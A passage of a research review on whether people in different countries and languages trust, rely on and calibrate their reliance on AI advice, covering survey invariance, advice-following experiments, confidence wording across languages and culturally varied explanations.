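Country B seems more trusting by 0.4 points, the same as the gap between Germany (3.5) and the United Kingdom (3.9) in the 47-country survey. An invariance test could detect the problem because country B is higher on only one item. But if people in country B added 0.4 to all three answers, every item would rise together, and the test could not distinguish this from higher trust. Passing the test therefore does not rule out a national habit of giving high ratings.

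*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) tested a trust questionnaire in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia. The 586 participants watched a short video about facial recognition and rated their trust in it. The researchers dropped two items that worked badly in some countries, then checked whether the remaining items combined into scores in the same way in each pair of countries. Only three of the ten pairs passed: Singapore with Brazil, Singapore with Estonia, and Malaysia with Mongolia.

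Chance alone probably doesn't explain the seven failures. Each pair had to pass on five scores, and with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, we'd expect only two or three pairs to fail if the questionnaire worked identically everywhere. But the passes are also weak evidence that scores are comparable. Singapore passed with both Brazil and Estonia, so Brazil and Estonia should be comparable with each other, yet that pair failed. With only 107 to 133 people per country, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, the test could easily have missed real differences.

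Measures of general attitudes to AI seem to have the same problem. *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)* (Talik, 2025) tested a short questionnaire in Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The factor structure was the same in all three countries and the loadings partly matched, but the intercepts differed, so the countries' average scores aren't comparable. Because these countries are fairly similar, the result is more worrying for comparisons between less similar ones, such as Nigeria and Finland.

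Comparisons within a country may be safer. Gnambs (2025) reports that a questionnaire about AI in work, healthcare and education worked the same way across sex, age, education and employment status among 1,083 people in Germany. They could all answer in the same language, which avoids translation problems.

### What a trust score can predict

Surveys of trust are reasonably good at showing where people are open to AI. In the 47-country survey, trust correlated at 0.70 with accepting the use of AI and at 0.48 with using it. A hospital chain choosing where to introduce an AI booking system could learn something from the large difference in trust between Nigeria and Finland, but shouldn't rely much on a difference of a few tenths of a point.

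The surveys can't show whether people's trust is warranted, because that also depends on how often the AI is right. Finns who refuse to use an AI health adviser may be missing out on good advice, or the adviser may be endangering Nigerians who believe it.

Questions about past behaviour come a little closer to measuring how people use AI. About two-thirds of employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. But people can only report the mistakes they noticed, so a country where workers check AI's answers carefully might have more reported mistakes than one where workers never check.

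Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that willingness to rely on AI fell between 2022 and 2024 because people came to understand its limits better. That may be right, but AI systems also became much more capable in that period. If trust fell while the systems became more reliable, some people may have moved from trusting AI too much to trusting it too little. Finding out would require observing what people do when an AI gives them right and wrong answers.

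## Do people in different countries follow AI advice differently?

People in different countries seem to differ less in experiments that record how they use AI advice than they do in surveys. But most of these experiments measure only how much people rely on AI. To compare how well calibrated that reliance is, researchers need to know how often people in each country follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice, and they have rarely, if ever, published both rates.

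### Friend or enemy?

The largest of these experiments is about identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. (The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers.) Participants decided whether a plane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy:

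1. A participant learned to tell the planes apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. She practised on five planes and found out each time whether she was right.
2. In each of ten test rounds, she had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden plane.
3. In most rounds she then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its recommendation was right.
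4. She kept her answer or changed it.

The survey took place in 2022, when few participants can have used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which came out that November.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how a person's background in AI affects reliance on it. They scored background from 0 to 1, based on what people knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. Their model predicts that people with the least background change their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

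Based on the published coefficients, switching rose with AI background up to an index score of about 0.42, then fell. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people in the study, more background in AI went with slightly more switching.

The switching rate also doesn't measure over-reliance by itself, because it combines people who use the AI well by correcting a wrong answer with people who give up a right answer on the AI's advice.

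The task makes switching even harder to interpret. Participants averaged 53% in practice, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The advice was right about half the time, so someone who was guessing would have done about as well by always following it as by always ignoring it. Some people may also have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. The experiment can't show how many, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

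An appendix to the preprint comes closer to measuring calibration. It shows how often people who switched between a right and a wrong answer ended up with the right one. Among people who had done badly during practice, this rate rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Those who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to switch. This measure leaves out people who kept a wrong answer despite good advice, so it can't show under-reliance.

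Horowitz and Kahn use nationality only as a statistical control in their nine-country study. Their model gives each country its own baseline rate of switching, but the preprint doesn't report these rates.

The model puts a rough limit on how much the countries can have differed. Together, country, age, gender, education, practice score, task difficulty and the description of the adviser explained 1.5% of the variation in whether people switched after AI advice. Even if country explained all of that, two countries picked at random would typically differ by only about six percentage points in how often people switched. That is less than half the expected gap between two countries in willingness to accept an AI doctor. Two countries with the same switching rate could still differ in calibration.

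### What cadets did with wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did separate right advice from wrong. In 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check all three features of the plane themselves.

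| | Young public, nine countries | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 52% | 77% |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (model prediction) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected right AI advice (share of all AI rounds) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, although they reported slightly more trust in AI. In the researchers' statistical model, neither a person's attitude to AI nor their background in it significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. A trust score therefore seems a poor guide to over-reliance, at least on this task. The groups did differ clearly on one item in the trust questionnaire, which asked whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. More of the public agreed than disagreed, while slightly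 more cadets disagreed than agreed.

The last row of the table probably doesn't measure under-reliance. The advice was right in about half the rounds, so 45.1% of all rounds would mean people rejected about nine-tenths of the right advice. The figure more likely includes rounds in which people agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to switch. Cadets also probably made fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, so similar figures in this row don't show that both groups were equally unwilling to change their answers.

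The cadets were all American, but they were also training to be officers, took courses that covered AI, were better at the task and took part three years later. Their results therefore don't show that Americans are better calibrated than other people. Kahn and colleagues think training is the likely reason for the results but acknowledge that they can't prove it. If they are right, an institution can halve over-reliance among its own members, a larger effect than any difference between countries found so far.

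The nine-country data could probably show whether over-reliance differs between countries. In the easier rounds, each country's 1,000 participants should together have received wrong AI advice about 1,100 times, enough to reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points between two countries. Kahn and colleagues pooled the countries instead of comparing them, and used only the young and university-educated participants.

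### Different trust, similar choices

People in China and the United States differ in how much they trust AI relative to other people. In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026), 289 people in China and 288 in the United States rated the trustworthiness of family, friends, strangers and two kinds of AI. "Embodied" AI meant devices such as robot vacuum cleaners and drones, and "disembodied" AI meant software such as chatbots.

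Chinese and American participants both trusted AI less than their family and close friends, and more than strangers. But Chinese participants trusted AI clearly more than ordinary friends and relatives they didn't know well (d = 0.77), while Americans trusted AI and these acquaintances about equally (d = 0.04).

Unlike surveys that ask only about AI, this design has each participant rate both people and machines, so a national habit of giving high ratings would largely cancel out. But a wide gap between ratings of AI and acquaintances can come from high trust in AI or from low trust in acquaintances. "Trust" also covers very different judgments here, such as whether a friend will keep a secret and whether a robot vacuum will avoid falling down the stairs.

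Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese people judge embodied AI somewhat as they judge people, while Americans treat AI as a tool. Part of their evidence is that a general tendency to trust others was linked to trust in embodied AI in China but not in the United States. However, Americans' answers to the four questions measuring this tendency were barely correlated. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the answers to a set of questions are with each other, was 0.26, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. With such an unreliable measure, the study could easily have missed a real link among Americans.

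These are all attitudes, so they don't show whether someone in China would follow a chatbot's advice over a friend's. *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) measured both trust and choices, comparing 302 people in India with 351 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About three-quarters of the OECD participants were in Europe.

Participants operated a simulated drone, either to rescue people or to limit deaths in a counter-terrorism mission. In each round they had 30 seconds to choose between three options, with advice from an AI or a human expert. Options with larger benefits were less likely to succeed. For example, one might offer a 50% chance of saving ten people, which would save more people on average than another option's 90% chance of saving four.

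OECD participants rated the AI's abilities about half a point above the human expert's, while Indian participants rated the human's about a quarter of a point above the AI's. Both groups considered the human more morally trustworthy. Yet neither group followed one adviser significantly more often than the other. The published estimates imply that OECD participants followed advice about 54% of the time and Indian participants about 53%.

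The advice may have had very little influence on anyone, so the results don't show that trust made no difference to people's choices. The advisers never recommended the clearly poor option, and someone who ignored the advice and picked at random between the other two would have agreed with it half the time. If the advice did have little influence, the experiment was unlikely to find a difference between populations. Recording what people would have chosen without advice, as the aircraft experiment did, would have helped to show how much the advice influenced them.

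Agrawal and colleagues chose problems without a clear right answer, so their results can't show over-reliance or under-reliance. The samples also differed in more than nationality. The Indian participants were about ten years older on average and came from a different recruitment website, and fewer than a quarter of them were women, compared with more than half of the OECD group.

The groups differed much more in how they assigned responsibility. On a seven-point scale, Indian participants rated the AI's responsibility for the outcome at about 4.5, while OECD participants rated it at 2.6. Indian participants also held the AI's programmers and sellers more responsible. Although they assigned more responsibility to others, Indian participants didn't follow the AI more readily, and they felt just as responsible themselves as OECD participants did.

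### Moral advice

People can also be influenced by an adviser they say they don't trust. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their moral judgments towards the AI's advice.

The kind of advice mattered too. The preference for human advisers was stronger when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it recommended whatever produces the best overall outcome. People moved further towards the AI's advice when it was deontological, meaning that it put duties and rules first. For example, if a doctor could help several people by revealing one patient's secret, a utilitarian adviser might tell her to reveal it, while a deontological one might tell her to keep her promise of secrecy.

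The reported results combine all 12 countries, so they don't show whether the advice influenced people more in some countries than in others. They also can't show whether people followed right advice more than wrong advice, because people disagree about which moral advice is right.

Other research supports both parts of the result. In four earlier experiments with 2,604 people, described in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, participants were also averse to AI moral advisers, particularly when they gave utilitarian advice. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff had people make a moral decision, receive advice from an AI or a human, and decide again. AI and human advice had about the same effect on their decisions.

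People may judge the advice itself more than the AI that gives it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that people decide whether to defer to an AI one response at a time, and don't base the decision on its past performance. So someone who distrusts AI in general may still accept an answer that sounds sensible to them.

This would help explain why populations that differ in trust don't reliably differ in reliance. It also makes calibration harder, because a user who ignores an adviser's record has to spot each mistake from the answer itself, which is hardest on the subjects where she needs advice. Jones and colleagues found something similar with reasoning questions when participants received no feedback.

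### Stricter norms and more reliance

*Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026) makes the clearest claim that culture affects how much people rely on AI. In its experiment, 172 managers in seven countries read short scenarios about strategic decisions made with AI. Managers in countries with "tighter" cultures relied more on the AI.

Tight cultures have strong social norms and little tolerance for people who break them, while loose cultures have weaker norms and allow more variation in behaviour. For example, someone who talks loudly on a train might get disapproving looks from the whole carriage in a tight culture but little reaction in a loose one. Zhang and colleagues treat China as a tight culture and the United States as a loose one, at least for norms of honesty. Tightness differs from collectivism because it concerns how strictly people enforce norms, and those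 could include norms of self-reliance.

Strict norms can either encourage or discourage reliance on AI. If a profession considers it shameful to let a machine make decisions, tightness should make its members rely on AI less. Consistent with this, the study's other main finding was that reliance in tighter cultures rose further when the government endorsed AI, perhaps because managers took the endorsement as a sign of what others expected of them.

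The sample averages about 25 managers per country, which is small for a comparison of cultures. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect a difference between two countries only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Combining all seven countries helps, but they still provide only seven national cultures. If researchers compared only the seven national averages, the correlation between tightness and reliance would have to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Wealth, experience with AI or the kinds of company in the sample could also differ between tight and loose countries.

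The result shows how much managers relied on the advice, but doesn't separate good advice from bad, so it can't show which managers were better at judging when to rely on it. Whichever managers judged better, a government's endorsement is a worrying influence because it may have little to do with how accurate a particular system is. Managers may also behave differently when their own company's money is at stake.

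### From labels to chatbots

In the aircraft and drone experiments, the "AI" was essentially a label that researchers put on recommendations they had arranged. A current chatbot can give reasons, answer objections and keep arguing, so the earlier results may not apply to it. People's knowledge of AI has changed too. In the 2022 survey, 25 of about 9,000 participants (about 0.3%) answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 14% of the cadets in 2025. The cadets are an unusual group, but the 2022 curve may no longer describe how people with different backgrounds in AI respond to it.

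Advice that is right only half the time is useful for studying over-reliance, but it doesn't represent a good AI system well. Suppose a user would get 60 of 100 answers right alone, and her AI gets 95 right. She would be wrong five times if she always followed it and 40 times if she always ignored it. Experiments meant to apply to current systems should therefore examine whether people in some countries reject good advice as carefully as they examine over-reliance.

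Few experiments have compared countries using a real chatbot, and those few don't establish whether people in different countries follow AI advice differently. The six-country trust game used one, but it measured how many points people sent, not whether they followed advice. Jones and colleagues used a real chatbot and questions with known answers, so running their experiment in several countries would show how often people in each follow right and wrong advice. Researchers would need to translate the chatbot's replies carefully, since a phrase that sounds cautious in one language may sound confident in another.

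## Does an AI's stated confidence mean the same in every language?

A chatbot can state its confidence as a percentage, but it more often uses words such as "I think" or "definitely", which linguists call epistemic markers. If "I think it's safe" sounds like a warning in one language and ordinary politeness in another, a faithful translation will lead some users to check the answer while others accept it.

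### Hedging habits in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) summarises earlier research on how people express certainty. English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions, such as "I'm pretty sure" or "I believe". Japanese speakers routinely use weak ones, such as "I think" or "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use strong ones, such as "definitely", more often. The paper describes these habits as robust across speakers and subjects. But much of the research it cites is about careful writing, such as book reviews, scientific papers and accounting standards, and people may hedge differently when they chat.

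The more often people hedge, the less their listeners learn from each hedge. Suppose Maria and Paul each answer 100 questions and are each sure of 80 answers. Maria says "I think" only when she is unsure. Paul says it when he is unsure and also before 60 of the answers he is sure of. He is unsure of only a quarter of the answers he hedges, so anyone who looked them all up would mostly waste their time.

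A Japanese user who ignores a chatbot's "I think" may be applying a sensible rule she learned from talking with people. Whether the rule works for a chatbot depends on how often the chatbot's hedged answers are wrong.

### How GPT-4o worded its answers

Rathi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, all from 2024. They used 7,494 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The Japanese version was a machine translation that people had checked by hand, and the researchers translated the same questions into French, German and Mandarin by machine. They then followed these steps:

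1. For each language, ten people wrote five expressions of certainty and five of uncertainty.
2. The researchers put the ten most common expressions into a prompt with ten solved questions. Half of the solutions came with a confident comment ("I'm sure it's A") and half with an uncertain one ("It might be B").
3. The model answered each new question in the same format. With three sets of example questions, this gave 22,482 answers per language.
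4. Three annotators per language rated how certain GPT-4o's expressions sounded, from 1 to 7. Ratings of 1–2 counted as weak, 3–5 as moderate and 6–7 as strong, and the majority decided. For Llama's answers, the researchers trained a program to imitate the annotators.

GPT-4o's wording broadly matched the habits that linguists had described. Among answers with a marker, 59% used weak wording in Japanese, compared with 4% in English and 9% in French. The share with strong wording was 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. But some of this pattern could come from the prompts. If the Japanese participants mostly wrote "I think" when asked for an uncertain expression, GPT-4o would have had many examples of it to copy.

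The grades are also difficult to compare. Annotators graded the closest Japanese equivalent of "I think it's X" as weak, but the closest French and German equivalents as moderate. This may be a real difference between the languages, or just between the annotators. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English.

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
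|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a marker | 29% | 89% | 55% | 77% | 23% |
| Wrong answers overall | 19.0% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.9% | 24.3% |
| Wrong answers among those with strong wording | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 18% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong more often in the other four languages than in English. This doesn't necessarily mean it was worse at judging its own certainty. Its error rate was higher in Japanese than in English by 3.6 percentage points for strongly worded answers and by 3.9 points overall, so it may simply have made more mistakes in Japanese.

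Poor translations could account for some of those mistakes. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) found major defects in 38 of the 144 items it checked from a professionally translated edition of MMLU. But in *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026), two newer models did no worse on machine translations of questions from an international school test than on the official human translations.

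### Rely on it or look it up

Rathi and colleagues then tested how people respond to the wording. They recruited 45 people for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. All reported advanced proficiency. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models rarely produced weak markers in it.

Participants saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. Each participant finished all the questions in one language before starting the other. For each language, the researchers used five strong openings, 15 moderate ones, five weak ones and five plain ones such as "The answer is...".

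People relied on replies that expressed strong confidence 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether the reply expressed weak, moderate or strong confidence. German speakers relied on strongly confident replies slightly less in German than in English, and French speakers responded to expressions of confidence in much the same way in French and English.

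The weak expressions weren't equivalent across the two languages, so the result doesn't necessarily show that Japanese speakers ignore hedges, which is roughly how the researchers interpret it. GPT-4o's most common weak expressions in English included "It might be X" and "It could be X", while those in Japanese included "I think X is correct". Many people would rely more on the Japanese expression even in translation. This difference can't explain why strong Japanese wording also increased reliance, though.

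### Testing the risk formula

To estimate how often confident wording leads people to accept a wrong answer, Rathi and colleagues multiply two rates:

overreliance risk = P(rely | strong wording) × P(wrong | strong wording)

For GPT-4o, this gives 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.5% in English and 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.7% in Japanese, with French (8.7%) and German (9.6%) in between. The Japanese figure is nearly 1.6 times the English one. More of that difference comes from the model than from its users, because the error rate is 1.32 times as high in Japanese while the reliance rate is 1.19 times as high.

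The English figure of 66% is also an average over all three groups of bilinguals, so the reliance gap does not quite compare people with themselves. French speakers responded to markers about equally in both languages, yet their French figure is only 55%, so they were probably below average in English too, and at least one other group was above average. If that was the Japanese speakers, the gap between 66% and 79% overstates the effect of language.

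A larger problem is that the formula covers only strongly worded answers, so it ignores how often the model uses strong wording in each language. In English, 42% of the answers with markers were strong, so the risk per answer from strong wording is 42% × 7.5%, or about 3.1%. The Japanese risk would be higher only if more than about 27% of the Japanese answers were strong. The paper shows that share in a chart but doesn't print the number. Since 59% of the Japanese answers were weak, the share is at most 41%, which would give a risk of 4.8%. A share of 20% would give a risk of 2.3%, lower than in English.

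A complete estimate must also include wrong answers with weak or moderate wording, because people accept some of those too:

risk per answer = sum over each kind of wording of (share of answers × error rate × reliance rate)

The table below combines the published figures with some invented ones. It assumes that 20% of Japanese answers are strong, that in both languages a quarter of all other answers are wrong (which fits GPT-4o's overall accuracy), and that people rely on those answers 20% or 30% of the time.

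| | English | Japanese, same response to hedges | Japanese, more reliance on hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wording | 42% × 11.3% × 66% = 3.1% | 20% × 14.9% × 79% = 2.3% | 20% × 14.9% × 79% = 2.3% |
| Other wording | 58% × 25% × 20% = 2.9% | 80% × 25% × 20% = 4.0% | 80% × 25% × 30% = 6.0% |
| Risk per answer | 6.0% | 6.3% | 8.3% |

The extra hedging in Japanese almost makes up for the extra mistakes if people respond to hedges in the same way in both languages, but not if they rely on hedged answers more in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues may therefore be right that Japanese users face a higher risk, but the best evidence for this is how people responded to hedged answers, which their formula leaves out.

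The formula also combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from trivia questions that the researchers chose because few people would know the answers. Multiplying the two rates assumes that people are as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. That had to be true in the trivia task because nobody saw the AI's answer, but in real use, a nurse might notice that a confident answer about a drug dose is wrong.

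Most chatbot answers may contain no confidence marker. Even with ten examples to copy, GPT-4o used one in only 29% of its English answers, and the researchers excluded the rest. They also note that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. French and German speakers relied on plain answers less in those languages than in English, so the differences between languages in everyday use may not match those in the formula.

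### Why bilinguals isolate language but not culture

A participant who answers in two languages has the same upbringing, education and general trust in AI in both. If she relies on the AI more in Japanese, none of these can explain the difference. Testing the same people in two languages therefore isolates the effect of language much better than comparing people in Japan with people in the United States, who differ in many other ways.

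The experiment can't show the effect of culture, because a person's culture stays much the same when they switch language. Its results describe how bilingual people read Japanese, and some of them may have grown up in Ohio and learned it at university. Someone in Osaka who speaks no English might respond differently. Bilingual people may also carry habits from one language into the other. If a Japanese speaker ignores "I think" in English as well, the experiment will show a smaller gap than a comparison between people who speak only Japanese and people who speak only English.

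Other things besides wording may also change with the language. For example, someone who reads Japanese more slowly than English might rely on the AI to avoid searching Japanese websites. A larger study could include people who speak only one of the languages and bilingual people who grew up in each country.

### Are newer models better calibrated?

Confident answers have become more accurate over time. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024), an earlier study of English, found that on average, 47% of confidently worded answers were wrong, compared with 11% for GPT-4o in the newer study. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differed. If a current model's confident answers were wrong 2% of the time in both languages, the risk of a user relying on a wrong one would be 1.3% in English and 1.6% in Japanese, based on the reliance rates above.

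Newer research on confidence across languages mostly measures models without asking people whether they would rely on the answers. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of small and medium-sized open models, using the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers with similar probabilities and compared each group's average probability with the share of answers that were right. If a group's average probability is 80% but only 60% of its answers are right, its error is 20 points.

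Seven of the eight model families were better calibrated in English than in other languages. Llama 3's average error was 4.6 points in English and 23.1 in other languages. For Qwen3, which Alibaba trained on text in 119 languages, the figures were 12.1 and 13.7, so broad training may narrow the gap. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, which was designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language. Aya was also better calibrated in Japanese than in English, so a company can't assume that every model will be poorly calibrated in the same languages.

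Users normally don't see these probabilities, and a model's wording may not reflect them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists English phrases that GPT-4o used on science questions, with the average probability for each. "I'm confident" had a lower average (0.65) than "I think" (0.71). Someone who checks the "I think" answers and accepts the "I'm confident" ones would, on average, be accepting the answers with lower probabilities.

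The language used to ask a model about its confidence can also affect how well that confidence matches its accuracy. Yeom and colleagues had ten small open models answer questions, then asked each model, in six languages, whether its own answer was true. The answers stayed the same, but changing the language of this second question shifted calibration error by up to four points. A developer who checks a Hindi chatbot's confidence with English instructions may therefore get a different result from one who uses Hindi.

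Some current models also discuss their limits more openly in some languages than in others. *One Model, Many Personalities*, by the blogger hilaryan, describes research by Anthropic, which found that its model Claude was most cautious in English and most candid about its limitations in Dutch. The researchers suggest that uneven training data could be the cause, and they aren't sure how much of the variation is desirable.

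Training models on automated grades could teach them to drop hedges and sound more confident in several languages at once. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of equally correct answers, one assertive and one hedged, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It preferred the assertive answer in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and rated the other four as ties.

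Datta and Baitalik also show that bad translation can look like a difference between languages. In their pilot, when the grader saw each answer alone, it accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. After they rewrote some unnatural phrases, especially in Hindi, and tested many more questions, it accepted nearly all correct answers of both kinds.

### Where the same trust is less warranted

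Even if confidence statements worked equally well in every language, people would still need to rely less on a system in languages where it makes more mistakes. Suppose two people each accept 90% of an AI's answers without looking closely. If the AI is right 90% of the time in English and 78% of the time in Yoruba, the English speaker would accept 9 wrong answers in every 100 questions, and the Yoruba speaker about 20.

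For the best models, accuracy gaps between languages are now small on standard tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives each model's score on an exam-style test in other languages as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.5% in Japanese, 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. In 2025, Anthropic reported 89.5% in Swahili and 78.9% in Yoruba for Claude Opus 4, though on a different translation of the test.

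Sapenov and Savelka found similarly small gaps among the five languages that Rathi and colleagues studied. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, answered at least 96.8% of the questions correctly in each of the five when they used the most reasoning. The lowest score in any of 43 languages was 88%, for Claude in Greek. With only 25 questions, each was worth four percentage points, so most of the differences mean little. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower in English than its average across languages.

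Smaller models still have larger accuracy gaps between languages. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, reaches 87% of its English score in Yoruba. If it got 90% right in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba, and its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 22%. The small open models that Yeom and colleagues tested were about 20 percentage points less accurate on Hindi questions than on English ones. The researchers first tried an AI grader, which underestimated this gap at four points because it marked many wrong multiple-choice answers as correct.

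Translated exams also miss some of what people ask about. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that models rank American holidays accurately but do much worse on important events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. When models don't know a subject, they often give a fluent wrong answer with no sign of doubt. People who type Indian languages in Latin letters, as many do in messages, also get worse results than those who use the native script.

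A well-calibrated model can still get most answers wrong. In Yoruba, the version of Llama 3 that Zhou and colleagues tested had a calibration error of 8 points, lower than the 14 in French. But it answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options. It rightly assigned its answers low probabilities, but a user who saw only a fluent answer wouldn't have known how uncertain it was. Whether Nigerians' high trust in AI is excessive depends partly on which model they use and whether they write to it in English or Yoruba.

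## Do people from different cultures need different explanations of AI decisions?

When an AI gives reasons for its answer, users can check those reasons. But people from different cultures may expect different kinds of reasons, so an explanation that helps users in Chicago catch a mistake might be of little help to users in Chennai.

It is plausible that people from different cultures need different explanations of AI decisions, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. The main argument for it relies on research into how people explain each other's behaviour. A detailed study found that health workers in rural India misunderstood the AI explanations, which is a more basic problem.

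### The case for cultural differences

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Most AI explanations for ordinary users are internalist. They describe how the model reached its output, often in words such as "thinks" or "knows".
2. Many researchers favour this style because they assume that people in general explain behaviour by what is going on in someone's mind.
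3. That assumption fits individualist, mostly Western societies. People in collectivist societies more often explain behaviour by roles, norms and circumstances.
4. People in collectivist societies may therefore find the usual AI explanations unsatisfying and trust them less.

Suppose a nurse helps a patient in trouble. One observer might explain this by saying that she is a caring person, and another by saying that looking after patients is her job. Both can be right, and each would probably accept the other's explanation. The claim is only about which kind of explanation people tend to give.

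To make the contrast concrete, Peters and Carman took explanations from earlier experiments and wrote externalist versions of them. Here are two of their pairs:

| | Internalist original | Externalist version |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier, shown with (for example) a diagram of its decision steps | "Here is why the classifier thinks so" | It produced this output because "classification rules specify that given x, y is the case" |
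| Wiski, a learning app that recommends exercises | "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" | This exercise was the right level for most Wiski users at your stage |

Peters and Carman accept that engineers need to see inside a model to fix it, so their argument is about explanations for everyone else. They also acknowledge that there is no data on whether people from different cultures respond differently to these pairs. Their summary for a general audience, *Understanding AI outputs* (AIhub, 2024), has a less careful headline, which says the study shows a "pro-Western cultural bias" in how AI decisions are explained. The text below it says only that existing systems may suit individualist populations best.

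### How people explain each other

One of the best-known studies behind the third step is Miller's 1984 comparison of Americans with Hindus in India. She asked people to explain somebody else's behaviour, then counted how many explanations cited the person's character or attitudes and how many cited the situation. According to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook chart of her data, Americans cited character or attitudes more often, and the gap was wider among adults than among children. That suggests people pick up the habit as they grow up, as we'd expect if it comes from their culture.

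Morris and Peng's *Culture and Cause* (1994) found a similar difference outside the laboratory. In reports of the same crimes, English-language newspapers wrote more about the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers wrote more about the circumstances. Chinese survey respondents also differed from American respondents in how far they thought different circumstances might have prevented recent murders.

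In a review of this research, Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) conclude that explaining behaviour by character is widespread across cultures, including in East Asia. They attribute the cultural difference mainly to a stronger belief in East Asia that context matters. This gives designers a reason to add context to an explanation, but not to remove the internal reasons.

Attempts to repeat these findings have mostly tested a related habit called correspondence bias, which means inferring someone's attitude from their behaviour even when they had little choice in it. For example, a reader might decide that a student supports the death penalty because she wrote an essay in favour of it, although her teacher assigned her that side. Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama found that Americans and Japanese people were equally prone to this bias when the behaviour was still real evidence of the person's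 attitude. When it was almost no evidence, the Americans still showed a strong bias and the Japanese showed none.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments, including this one, in many countries. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in a database of replications, records the result as a success because participants again inferred the writer's attitude from the essay. That result confirms that the bias exists, but not that it differs between cultures. Across all 28 experiments, *Many Labs 2* found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. Only three effects varied significantly with how WEIRD a sample was, and correspondence bias was not one of them.

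This does not count as a failed replication of the cultural difference. In the news article *Psychology's Replication Crisis Is Running Out of Excuses*, Miyamoto objects that the analysis grouped together people from places as different as Mexico, Japan and South Africa. Critics have also calculated that the project had little chance of detecting cultural differences, although defining culture in other ways barely changed its conclusions. The third step is probably true of some populations on some tasks, but it is a weak basis for predictions about most of the world.

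### How much detail people want

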